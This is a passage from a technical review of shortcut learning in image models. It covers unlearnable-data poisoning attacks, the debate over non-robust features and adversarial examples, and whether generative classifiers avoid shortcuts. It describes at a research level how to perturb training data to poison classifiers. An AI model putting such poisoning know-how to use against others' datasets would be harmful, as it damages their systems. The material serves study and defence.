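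The shortcut explanation easily accounts for the network still learning depth, because a class pattern contains no information about how far away a wall is. Scene classification is harder to explain. The other tasks would make the network learn features of the room, but the pattern would still predict the scene label, and the part of the network that classifies scenes could still rely on it. How much this counts against the explanation depends on whether the same perturbations prevent a network trained only to classify these scenes from learning to do so. Ye and colleagues suggest that the tasks conflict and that the perturbations are more fragile than the features of the pictures.

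### Flat losses and mutual information

Their own explanation concerns the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the network's parameters. They measure how far the loss can change when they shift the parameters of one layer, $\theta_l$, by a small amount $v$:

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|.$$

A low value means the loss landscape is flat around those parameters, and they argue that the network can then learn little from training. Their "unlearnable distance" is the number of parameters for which the value exceeds a threshold, divided by the same count for a network trained on clean data. A low ratio is meant to indicate unlearnable data.

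On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 0.19 for error-minimising noise and 0.16 for the one-pixel attack. Flatness is compatible with the shortcut explanation here, because the shortcut could cause it. Once a network has fitted an easy pattern, its loss is close to zero, and small changes to the parameters may leave it there.

The accounts differ on attacks that lower accuracy without producing a flat landscape. On 100 classes of ImageNet, networks trained on error-minimising noise and on targeted adversarial examples both had 1.2% accuracy, but the ratio was 0.01 for the noise and 2.27 for the adversarial examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not truly unlearnable data. But four other attacks, including the synthetic mosaics, also had ratios above 1 and cut accuracy on these classes to 5% or less. Adversarial training restores accuracy on error-minimising data, so it should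 also raise the ratio, but the ratio fell from 0.19 to 0.12. Flatness therefore seems neither necessary for the loss of accuracy nor a reliable sign of it.

Zhu and colleagues instead propose mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. They estimated it between a network's features for clean images, $g(X)$, and its features for the perturbed versions, $g(X')$. The estimate was 0.71 for clean training data, 0.67 for random noise, and between 0.50 and 0.64 for nine effective attacks. Larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

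That figure includes random noise, which has almost no effect, and the researchers' own attack, which they designed to reduce mutual information. These two have the smallest and largest values on both measures. The correlation across the other eight attacks is 0.57, which is weak evidence from so few cases. Autoregressive patterns reduced mutual information the most of the eight but ranked fifth for damage.

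It is also unclear whether this is a different mechanism. If a network's response to a perturbed image depends almost entirely on the added pattern, its features will reveal little about the clean image. Low mutual information is then close to a measurement of the third claim. The attack is based on an upper bound on mutual information that falls as features within a class become more alike, so it optimises for that similarity. A simple pattern shared by a class would also make the features more alike.

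Zhu and colleagues' results on depth challenge the claim that unlearnable data works through linear separability, since simple networks should then lose the most accuracy. A two-layer fully connected network scored 56.2% after training on clean data, 55.8% after training on adversarial examples and 56.8% after training on autoregressive data. Error-minimising noise reduced its accuracy to 32.5%, still above the 24.2% of a ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues argue that deeper networks amplify small changes to the input, so a faint perturbation can alter their features more.

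### The narrow and the broad explanation

Linear separability, which Yu and colleagues call the "workhorse" of availability attacks, describes many of these attacks well, including those whose patterns orthogonal projection removes. It fails as a general explanation because autoregressive perturbations work without being linearly separable, and the fine-grained noise in Yu's own experiment was linearly separable but did not work.

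The broad thesis is that every effective attack adds a pattern that predicts the label and is easier for the network to fit than the objects. Autoregressive patterns are consistent with this if convolutional networks fit them easily. But LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, reached 73.3% accuracy when trained on autoregressive data and 80.7% when trained on clean data. It mostly learned the objects, even though a still smaller network can classify the perturbations on their own. Ease of fitting therefore has to be judged relative to both the network and the images that carry the pattern.

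The shortcut explanation risks circularity if a pattern is called easy for ResNet-18 only because it ruined a ResNet-18's accuracy, so researchers would need to measure ease separately. They could add the perturbations to unrelated images, train the same kind of network to predict the perturbation's class, and count the training steps it needs. Severe damage from an attack would count against the broad thesis if the network fitted the perturbations more slowly than the clean images. Damage that persisted after an intervention had demonstrably ended the network's reliance on the pattern would also count against it.

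Ren and colleagues swapped error-minimising perturbations between images of the same class, which keeps each perturbation paired with the same label. Test accuracy rose from 15.9% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.6% to 21.6% on CIFAR-100, whereas swapping synthetic mosaics made almost no difference. Most of the damage from error-minimising noise came from patterns that work on any image in the class, but some depended on the match between a perturbation and its original picture. If a network can fit a perturbation only together with that picture, the attack has created a feature of the combined image, and the broad thesis would have to cover features that cannot be tested separately from the picture.

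## Adversarial examples and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the main case for explaining adversarial examples by non-robust features. It argues that networks learn these features from natural images because the features help predict the label.

### Useful and robustly useful features

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

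$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

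Suppose the first coordinate of an input is $y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is $0.1y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first coordinate matches the label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second matches it 98% of the time. The usefulness of the coordinates themselves is 0.71 and 0.89, respectively. An attacker who can move either coordinate by 0.2 can lower these values to 0.57 and −0.89, so only the second feature is non-robust.

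The best classifier for these data gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. If the attacker moves the second coordinate by 0.2, accuracy falls to 9%. Ignoring that coordinate would make the classifier much harder to fool but would lower its accuracy on natural data by almost 15 percentage points, so training with an ordinary loss favours using it. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the directions in which the data vary and the distance measure that limits the attacker.

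Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every data distribution has non-robust features under this definition. For example, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile quantity unrelated to the label is useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such sums could not produce their experimental results, because a perturbation would change only the part unrelated to the label.

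### Training on images that look mislabelled

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and then perturbed every training image towards some other class, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. Each perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 values by about 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255. They labelled each perturbed image with the other class and trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

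In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so they labeled every dog "frog". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The table gives accuracy on clean test images with correct labels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
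| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stronger evidence. Each image in it has the next class's label, so every dog is labeled "frog", and a network that learned from the visible content would label clean dogs as frogs. The new network gave the next class's label for only 16.2% of clean test images and the true label for 43.7%. When the researchers instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on features that small changes can reverse, the new network gave the next class's label for 65.5% of images and the true label for 5.8%.

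Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, possibly because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that learned more from these images also tended to be fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, although five is a small sample.

### Leakage from robust features and from the source model

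In a published discussion of the paper, several researchers proposed other reasons for the new networks' success. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that perturbations can contain traces of robust features. If the labels are assigned at random, they are uncorrelated with the visible content, so even a slight push towards the assigned class creates a correlation that a network can learn. He trained a linear classifier using only ten features that were robust to perturbations of length 0.25. On clean images, where chance accuracy is 10%, it reached 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.8% after training on the next-class version.

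Robust features therefore account for some of the 63.3%, possibly more than a linear classifier can detect. Goh found no such leak in the next-class version and considers it plausible that non-robust features explain most of that result.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the information comes from the source model. He trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, used it to label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images, with the incorrect labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He regards this experiment and the one by Ilyas and colleagues as forms of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

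Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from unperturbed inputs with wrong labels. But his labels came from the source model, whereas in the next-class version they depend only on the true class, so any information from the source model must be in the perturbations. The original researchers add in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the effect occurs across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the source model's weights. Their own hypothesis, that it learns to use the same features, remains possible.

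### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran made adversarial examples that seem to exploit quirks of a single network. He chose perturbations that made one ResNet-18 give the wrong class while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the right one. He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations and with standard ones. The perturbations were limited to either 8/255 per value or a length of 2.5, five times the length limit in the original experiment.

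| Perturbation | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | True labels after retraining | Shifted labels after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but they did not fool new networks or teach them the true classes. This is good evidence that some adversarial examples do not depend on features that other networks would learn. It does not quite rule out useful features in the perturbations, because the method also pushes the ten other networks' predictions for each image towards its true class. This may strengthen features of that class, which would help a new network learn the shifted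 labels.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no non-robust features distinguish the classes, yet a network trained on it becomes vulnerable. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But for a ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change the prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which is overfitting to individual examples rather than reliance on a shortcut.

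Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that such features exist and that removing other flaws from networks will therefore not eliminate adversarial examples. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for the link between transfer and useful features, since perturbations that did not transfer also did not help a new network learn to classify images. Both positions can be true, but the replication shows that the original effect varies a good deal with the attack method. With standard perturbations of 8/255, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations.

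### Whether a non-robust feature is a shortcut

Unlike a planted pattern, a non-robust feature also predicts the label in natural test images, and a network that uses it classifies them more accurately. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training gave about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training gave 91%. Such a feature is a shortcut only if the network is judged against human perception, because people would not use the feature, or on robustness, because the designer needs the network to work on altered images too.

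The next-class experiment supports the first claim, that the feature predicts the training label. The feature only has to help with classification, so a network trained for another purpose might not use it.

The second claim is largely untested. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, training favours a feature because it is useful, regardless of how easy it is to fit. Their next-class network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content, but the attack had made the features in those perturbations stronger than they are in natural images. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) suggests that deep classifiers mainly exploit simple and brittle features. Its support includes similarities between the perturbations that fool a network on different images, but these give little direct evidence of how easily a network learns the features.

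The third claim is not needed. In the two-coordinate example, the best classifier uses both coordinates, and the attack works because the fragile one has more influence on the score.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the fourth claim by removing non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training image, then gave it the training image's label. The new images should therefore retain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on them gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under attack with perturbations of length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original data gave 4.5% under the same attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8%.

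Reliance on non-robust features seems to cause much of the vulnerability to small attacks. However, adversarial training gave 82.5% accuracy under the same attack, so either the filtering was incomplete or something else also contributes. For attacks of length 0.5, accuracy was 21.9% with filtered images and 70.9% with adversarial training.

### When networks can learn from perturbations alone

The next-class result is surprising because the perturbations are much fainter than the pictures. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gave the first proof that a network can learn from such perturbations, for two classes and a network with one hidden layer. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The training images $x_n$, with labels $y_n$, must be nearly perpendicular to one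 another, and training must continue indefinitely. An earlier theorem then implies that the network classifies an input $z$ by the sign of $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$, where every $\lambda_n$ is positive.

Let $u$ be the vector $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$ rescaled to length 1. The most effective perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ towards a label $t_n = \pm 1$ is $\varepsilon t_n u$, so every perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images. A second network trained on the perturbed images with the labels $t_n$ classifies $z$ by the sign of

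$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\langle u, z\rangle,$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are new positive weights. The first term comes from the pictures and the second from the perturbations. If the labels are random, the pictures' contributions largely cancel. The perturbations' contributions do not, because $t_n \cdot \varepsilon t_n u = \varepsilon u$ for every image. Repetition makes a faint common feature influential here, much as it does for a backdoor trigger that appears in hundreds of images.

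The proof explains the next-class result less well. With two classes, changing each label to the next class flips every label, so the images' contributions no longer cancel. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $N$ the number of images. If the images are exactly perpendicular and have equal lengths and weights, this limit keeps the second term below about 0.6 of the first, and the second network learns the wrong labels. Kumano and colleagues treat flipped labels separately and also assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

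They repeated the experiment with a different network on CIFAR-10 and got 77.1% accuracy with random labels and 42.8% with next-class labels. Their theory also predicts that a network should learn about natural images from perturbations added to random noise. This partly worked for handwritten digits, with accuracies of 28% to 33%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at chance.

The second proof, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), allows any data distribution, any perturbation size and a standard one-step attack. But it requires a network so wide that its parameters hardly move during training. The required width grows at least as fast as $d^2$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is about 9.4 million hidden units, ignoring other factors, though about 100 units were enough in the paper's tests on artificial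 data with 100 dimensions.

In this setting, the network trained on perturbations gives the same answer as the one trained on clean data at any input where simplified versions of the two networks' scores are both far enough from zero and have the same sign. The theorem can therefore be applied to "any data distribution", but this does not mean that most natural images meet its conditions. A larger input dimension always makes it easier for the scores to be far enough from zero, while more images or longer training help only up to a point.

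Both proofs cover shallow networks, whose perturbations consist of the training images rather than the more abstract features of deep networks. Results on artificial data can also fail to hold for real data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple Gaussian problem in which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which does not happen with CIFAR-10.

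### Vulnerability from the bias of gradient descent

Another line of theory attributes vulnerability to implicit bias, the tendency of training to select some of the many solutions that fit the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) considers two-layer ReLU networks trained in infinitely small steps with the logistic or exponential loss. This training favours solutions with a large margin relative to the size of the weights. The paper identifies datasets for which every network that satisfies the standard conditions for such a solution is vulnerable to small perturbations, even though some robust networks also fit the data.

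The linear rule in the first proof by Kumano and colleagues shows how this can happen. For $N$ perpendicular training images of length $\sqrt d$ with equal weights, the score of an input $z$ is $\sum_n y_n\langle x_n, z\rangle$. Each training image has a score of size $d$, and the score changes at a rate of $\sqrt{Nd}$ along its steepest direction, so a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/N}$ is enough to reach the decision boundary. The images are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a rule that gave each input the label of the nearest training image would withstand perturbations of length up to $\sqrt{d/2}$. With 100 images, this is about seven times the length that is enough for the linear rule.

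The calculation would be the same if the labels were random, and the learned direction would then not help predict the labels of new images. This kind of vulnerability therefore doesn't require a useful feature, and is closer to Nakkiran's examples than to those of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks can also be vulnerable without overfitting. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, for clustered data, two-layer ReLU networks can generalise well and still be non-robust, even when robust networks exist for the same data.

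Each of these theorems holds only for particular kinds of data, so the data still matter. Engstrom and colleagues note that ordinary training on their filtered images produced fairly robust networks, so the training method alone cannot account for the vulnerability. As with simplicity bias, what the network learns depends on which solutions fit the data and which of those training tends to find.

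### From fooling a network to spoiling its training data

Nakkiran also observed that the next-class experiment implies a poisoning attack, in which an attacker perturbs every image towards the next class but keeps its correct label. The only difference from the experiment is that every label moves back by one class. A network trained on this data should therefore assign clean images to the previous class in the list 43.7% of the time, for example labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. Its accuracy on the true labels should be 16.2%, which was the accuracy on shifted labels in the original experiment.

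Fowl and colleagues later used adversarial perturbations of this kind to make unlearnable data. The features that fool a trained network help a new network fit its training labels, but they indicate the wrong class in clean images, so they fully meet the definition of a shortcut.

However, fooling a trained network is not enough for this to work. With the classes in Nakkiran's experiment renamed in the same way, networks trained on his perturbed images with correct labels would classify 71% to 76% of clean images correctly, compared with 27% to 40% for standard perturbations. His perturbations fooled the original network almost as often as the standard ones, but they contained much less that new networks could learn in place of the pictures' content.

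## Whether generative training uses the shortcuts of classifiers

A pattern that ruins supervised training can be harmless under a different training objective, as Ren and colleagues found with contrastive learning. Generative training changes the objective even more, because the model has to account for the whole image.

### How much of the loss a label can remove

The two tasks can be compared in bits. If ten classes are equally common, naming the class of an image takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, which is also the average loss of a classifier that gives every class the same probability. A classifier can remove nearly all of this loss by learning a planted pattern that always matches the label. Once it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.015 bits.

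Many generative models train by maximum likelihood, so their loss is the number of bits they would need to encode an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at about 3 bits per value the loss is about 9,200 bits. A shortcut that revealed the label perfectly would reduce the loss by only 3.3 bits, or 0.04%. The model would still have to learn the contents of the picture to reduce the rest, so a label shortcut cannot remove the training signal for other features as it does in a classifier.

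Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, use the same comparison to explain why conditional generators often classify badly. They split the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y\mid x).$$

For a model that ignores the label, the second part of the loss is only $\log C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The CIFAR-10 model used 3.47 bits per value and classified 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but also raised the bits per value by about 2%, to 3.54.

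A conditional generator also learns a link between the prompt and the image, which is the main thing this comparison leaves out. That link lowers the loss by only about 3.3 bits, yet it determines whether the word "dog" produces a dog. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), which measures class labels in the same way, warns that their entropy reflects how much the condition varies, not how useful it is for generation. When a model is fine-tuned on a few pictures of one person, for instance, it might link the identifier token to a perturbation instead of the face.

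A classifier predicts the label from the pattern, but a conditional generator also works in the opposite direction. It receives the label and has to produce the whole image, so it must still draw the animal even if it produces the pattern.

For diffusion models the bit count is only a rough guide, because their loss is a squared error averaged over noise levels, and the label matters more at some levels than others. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (Handke, Koulischer et al., 2025) measures how much a noisy image $x_t$ reveals about its class $c$ as $H(c) - H(c\mid x_t)$, the reduction in uncertainty about the class. In a CIFAR-10 model, most of this information appeared at intermediate stages of generation and almost none at the end. A label that barely affects the average loss may therefore matter a good deal at the intermediate stages, when the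 content of the image is being determined.

### Training on a classifier's non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether features that help a classifier also help networks trained with other objectives. Li, Wang and colleagues used the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They made the robust versions with an adversarially trained network and did not limit how much each image could change. For the non-robust versions, they used an ordinary network and limited each change to a length of 0.5, so the images still looked like the unrelated photographs they started from.

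They trained networks on these images with four objectives: supervised classification, contrastive learning, masked-image modelling (filling in hidden parts of a picture) and diffusion. They then fitted a linear classifier (a linear probe) to each network's features on the same altered images and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set. To allow for differences between objectives, they divided each accuracy by the same objective's accuracy on the original data. They call this ratio relative usefulness, and judge whether a feature is truly useful by its lowest value across the four objectives.

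| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion | Published minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

The published minima for Tiny-ImageNet do not match the lowest values in the columns, which are 0.691 and 0.074. Each of those rows must contain an error, but the difference between robust and non-robust features is large whichever numbers are right.

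Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective. The minimum of 0.307 comes from masked-image modelling, and the results for diffusion are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, diffusion training on non-robust images gave about half the usual accuracy, a relative usefulness of about 0.5. Guessing would give 0.125 if the usual accuracy were 80%, so the diffusion model had learned a good deal. Traces of robust features in the perturbations, like those Goh found in the original experiment, could account for some of it.

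A low probe score also means only that the network represented the faint changes in the non-robust images weakly, or differently from the same features in natural images. The labels of the non-robust images match the faint changes but not the visible photographs. A diffusion model could therefore learn excellent features of the photographs and still score badly, because the probe would have to connect those features to unrelated labels. A low score is evidence that a classifier's shortcuts are weak for generators, but not that training on such images gives a generator poor features.

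The architecture changed along with the objective. The supervised baseline used a ResNet-50, contrastive learning used a ResNet-18, masked-image modelling used a small vision transformer, and diffusion used a U-Net, the usual network for removing noise. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted between 50 and 2,000 epochs. Architecture and training length may therefore explain some of the differences in the table.

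### Adversarial examples across objectives

If each training objective has its own non-robust features, adversarial examples made for a model trained with one objective should have little effect on a model trained with another. Li, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training objectives, even when the architecture was the same.

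They also compared attacks on different losses. An attack on the classification loss left accuracy at 0.8%, while an attack on the contrastive loss only lowered it from 78.5% to 70.3%. Part of this gap came from the complexity of the contrastive loss, since a simpler attack that pushed an image's features away from their original values lowered accuracy to 33.2%. They accept that the objectives are not completely separate.

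Generative training did not make the features robust. Linear probes on networks trained on natural images by masked-image modelling or diffusion classified only a few percent of test images correctly when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. These networks were slightly more robust than supervised ones, but small changes to an image could still reverse most of the features the probes used.

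The paper also challenges the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on robust features gives a fairly robust classifier. With perturbations of length 0.5, accuracy was about 15% under the type of attack Ilyas and colleagues used, but below 4% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. However, a later version of the paper reports that adding random flips, crops and colour changes during training raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 20.8%, close to the 21.9% in the original experiment. The weaker attack therefore cannot fully explain the original result.

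### Features taken from self-supervised models

The main experiment gives supervised learning an advantage, because the features came from supervised networks. In an appendix, Li, Wang and colleagues extracted non-robust features from networks trained with the other three objectives. For diffusion, they looked for a faint change to an image that led the model to reconstruct a different clean image when given the altered one. They then trained all four kinds of network on the extracted features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%.

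| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 22.2% | 41.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Masked-image | 14.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Diffusion | 12.5% | 9.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% |

Each set of features was most useful for the objective it came from. This also held when the researchers started from random noise instead of photographs, although masked-image features then helped masked-image modelling only half a percentage point more than they helped contrastive learning.

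The diffusion row is direct evidence that generators can learn from faint features that classifiers almost ignore. It does not show that a diffusion model relies on these features when it generates pictures, because the researchers made the changes for the same noise level at which they later probed the network's features, and generation passes through many levels.

### Generative models used as classifiers

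Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested generative training on shortcuts that occur in ordinary datasets. A generative classifier learns how probable an input is under each class, $p(x\mid y)$, and then chooses the class with the largest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. With a diffusion model and equally common classes, this means adding noise to the image, asking the model to estimate the noise once for each class label, and choosing the label that gives the smallest error:

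$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers averaged over 100 random noise samples per class in most of their image tests. For text, they trained a language model with a class marker at the start of each passage, then chose the marker that made the passage most probable.

They used five datasets. In Waterbirds the shortcut is the background, and in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it is the person's gender. Camelyon tests tumour detection on tissue slides from a new hospital, and FMoW tests satellite image classification across regions and years. In CivilComments, where the task is to label online comments as toxic or not, mentions of a demographic group can be the shortcut. In the table, "shifted" accuracy is accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst-classified group for the others.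 The middle column gives the best result from three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, usual test | Ordinary classifier, shifted | Best corrected classifier, shifted | Generative, usual test | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
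| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under distribution shift on every dataset, though it led by only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, its accuracy was 8 points higher than the ordinary classifier's on the worst group but 11 points lower on the usual test.

The researchers trained the classifiers and generators from scratch, but the diffusion models used images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. When the researchers replaced this encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy under distribution shift on Camelyon rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The encoder may therefore explain part of the gain on Waterbirds but not the general advantage.

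### Why generative classifiers do better

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the generative model's advantage to a training signal that persists throughout training. On CivilComments, the ordinary classifier's gradients quickly became small for comments that the shortcut classified correctly, as gradient starvation predicts, and later shrank for comments that the shortcut misclassified. The generative model's gradients stayed about equal in the two groups and grew slightly during training.

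The large gradients show that training was still changing the model, but not what the model learned from those changes. A language model can always make a particular comment more probable by learning its exact wording, so the gradients may be large even if the model isn't learning what makes a comment toxic.

In another experiment, the researchers moved the class marker to the end of each comment, so that the same network learned to predict the text and then the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, nearly the same as when it learned to predict only the label (35.7%) and well below the generative classifier's 61.4%. A network can therefore learn to generate the whole input and still use a shortcut when it predicts the label. The generative classifier's advantage seems to depend on choosing the class that best accounts for the whole input.

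Model size does not explain the results either. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds, and the networks trained with the two objectives on CivilComments were the same size.

### When the advantage disappears

Li, Kumar and Pathak used a simplified problem to compare which features are relied on by logistic regression and by linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the core feature is $y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious feature is $yB$ with probability $\rho = 0.9$ and $-yB$ otherwise, and about a thousand other coordinates contain only noise. The weights of linear discriminant analysis are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$, where $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes.

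With unlimited data, a core feature at its average value contributes $2/\sigma^2$ to the score for the correct class. A spurious feature that agrees with the label contributes

$$\frac{2\rho-1}{2\rho(1-\rho)},$$

which is 4.4 here and does not depend on $B$. Making the shortcut larger therefore gives it no extra influence, unlike in the two-feature logistic regression example. With $\sigma = 0.15$ the core feature contributes 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. In the experiments, discriminant analysis gave the spurious feature almost no weight after only 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to reduce its reliance on it.

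If $\sigma$ rises to 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6. By this calculation, discriminant analysis would classify just 63% of the examples correctly when the two features disagree. In the experiments, it did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. This may be partly because it treats the spurious feature, which has only two values, as Gaussian. The spurious feature should contribute $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, half of what the method assigns it.

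The results also depend on how much the noise coordinates vary. With 32 training examples, logistic regression did better than discriminant analysis on both ordinary and shifted data when these coordinates varied little. Discriminant analysis did better on both when they varied a lot, because logistic regression then used them to memorise examples. At intermediate levels of variation, logistic regression could be better on ordinary data and worse on shifted data. Generative classifiers can overfit too. On Camelyon, a generative model 5.5 times as large as another did worse on the new hospital.

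The formula suggests that generative classifiers may be less robust to planted patterns than to natural shortcuts. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the spurious feature's contribution grows without limit. It is about 50 when the feature is right 99% of the time, which is below the core feature's 89, but about 500 at 99.9%. A generative classifier of this kind gives the most weight to whichever feature predicts the class most consistently, and a pattern on every training image is more consistent than any animal's appearance. In real images, natural variation along the direction of the pattern would limit its weight. Still, the spurious features in Waterbirds and CelebA have exceptions in the training data, so doing well on those datasets does not imply that a generative classifier would be robust to unlearnable data. Training one on the perturbed datasets from the earlier experiments would test this.

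Classification is also a different task from generation, so a model could compare classes correctly and still generate something unwanted for a prompt. Li, Kumar and Pathak generated samples from the same starting noise at successive points in training on CelebA, and found that blond men became more likely over time. This suggests that the generator first associated blond hair with women and later weakened the association, although one series of pictures is weak evidence. Generators may learn easy correlations early, as classifiers do, but continue to correct them because their training loss can still be reduced.

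### Attacks on generative classifiers

Modelling the whole image does not guarantee resistance to small perturbations. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with two classes in a high-dimensional space. Most of class 0 lies in a thin shell around a ball of radius 1, and a small share lies inside the ball. A much smaller share of class 1 lies inside the ball and the rest is far away, so class 0 is the correct answer inside the ball.

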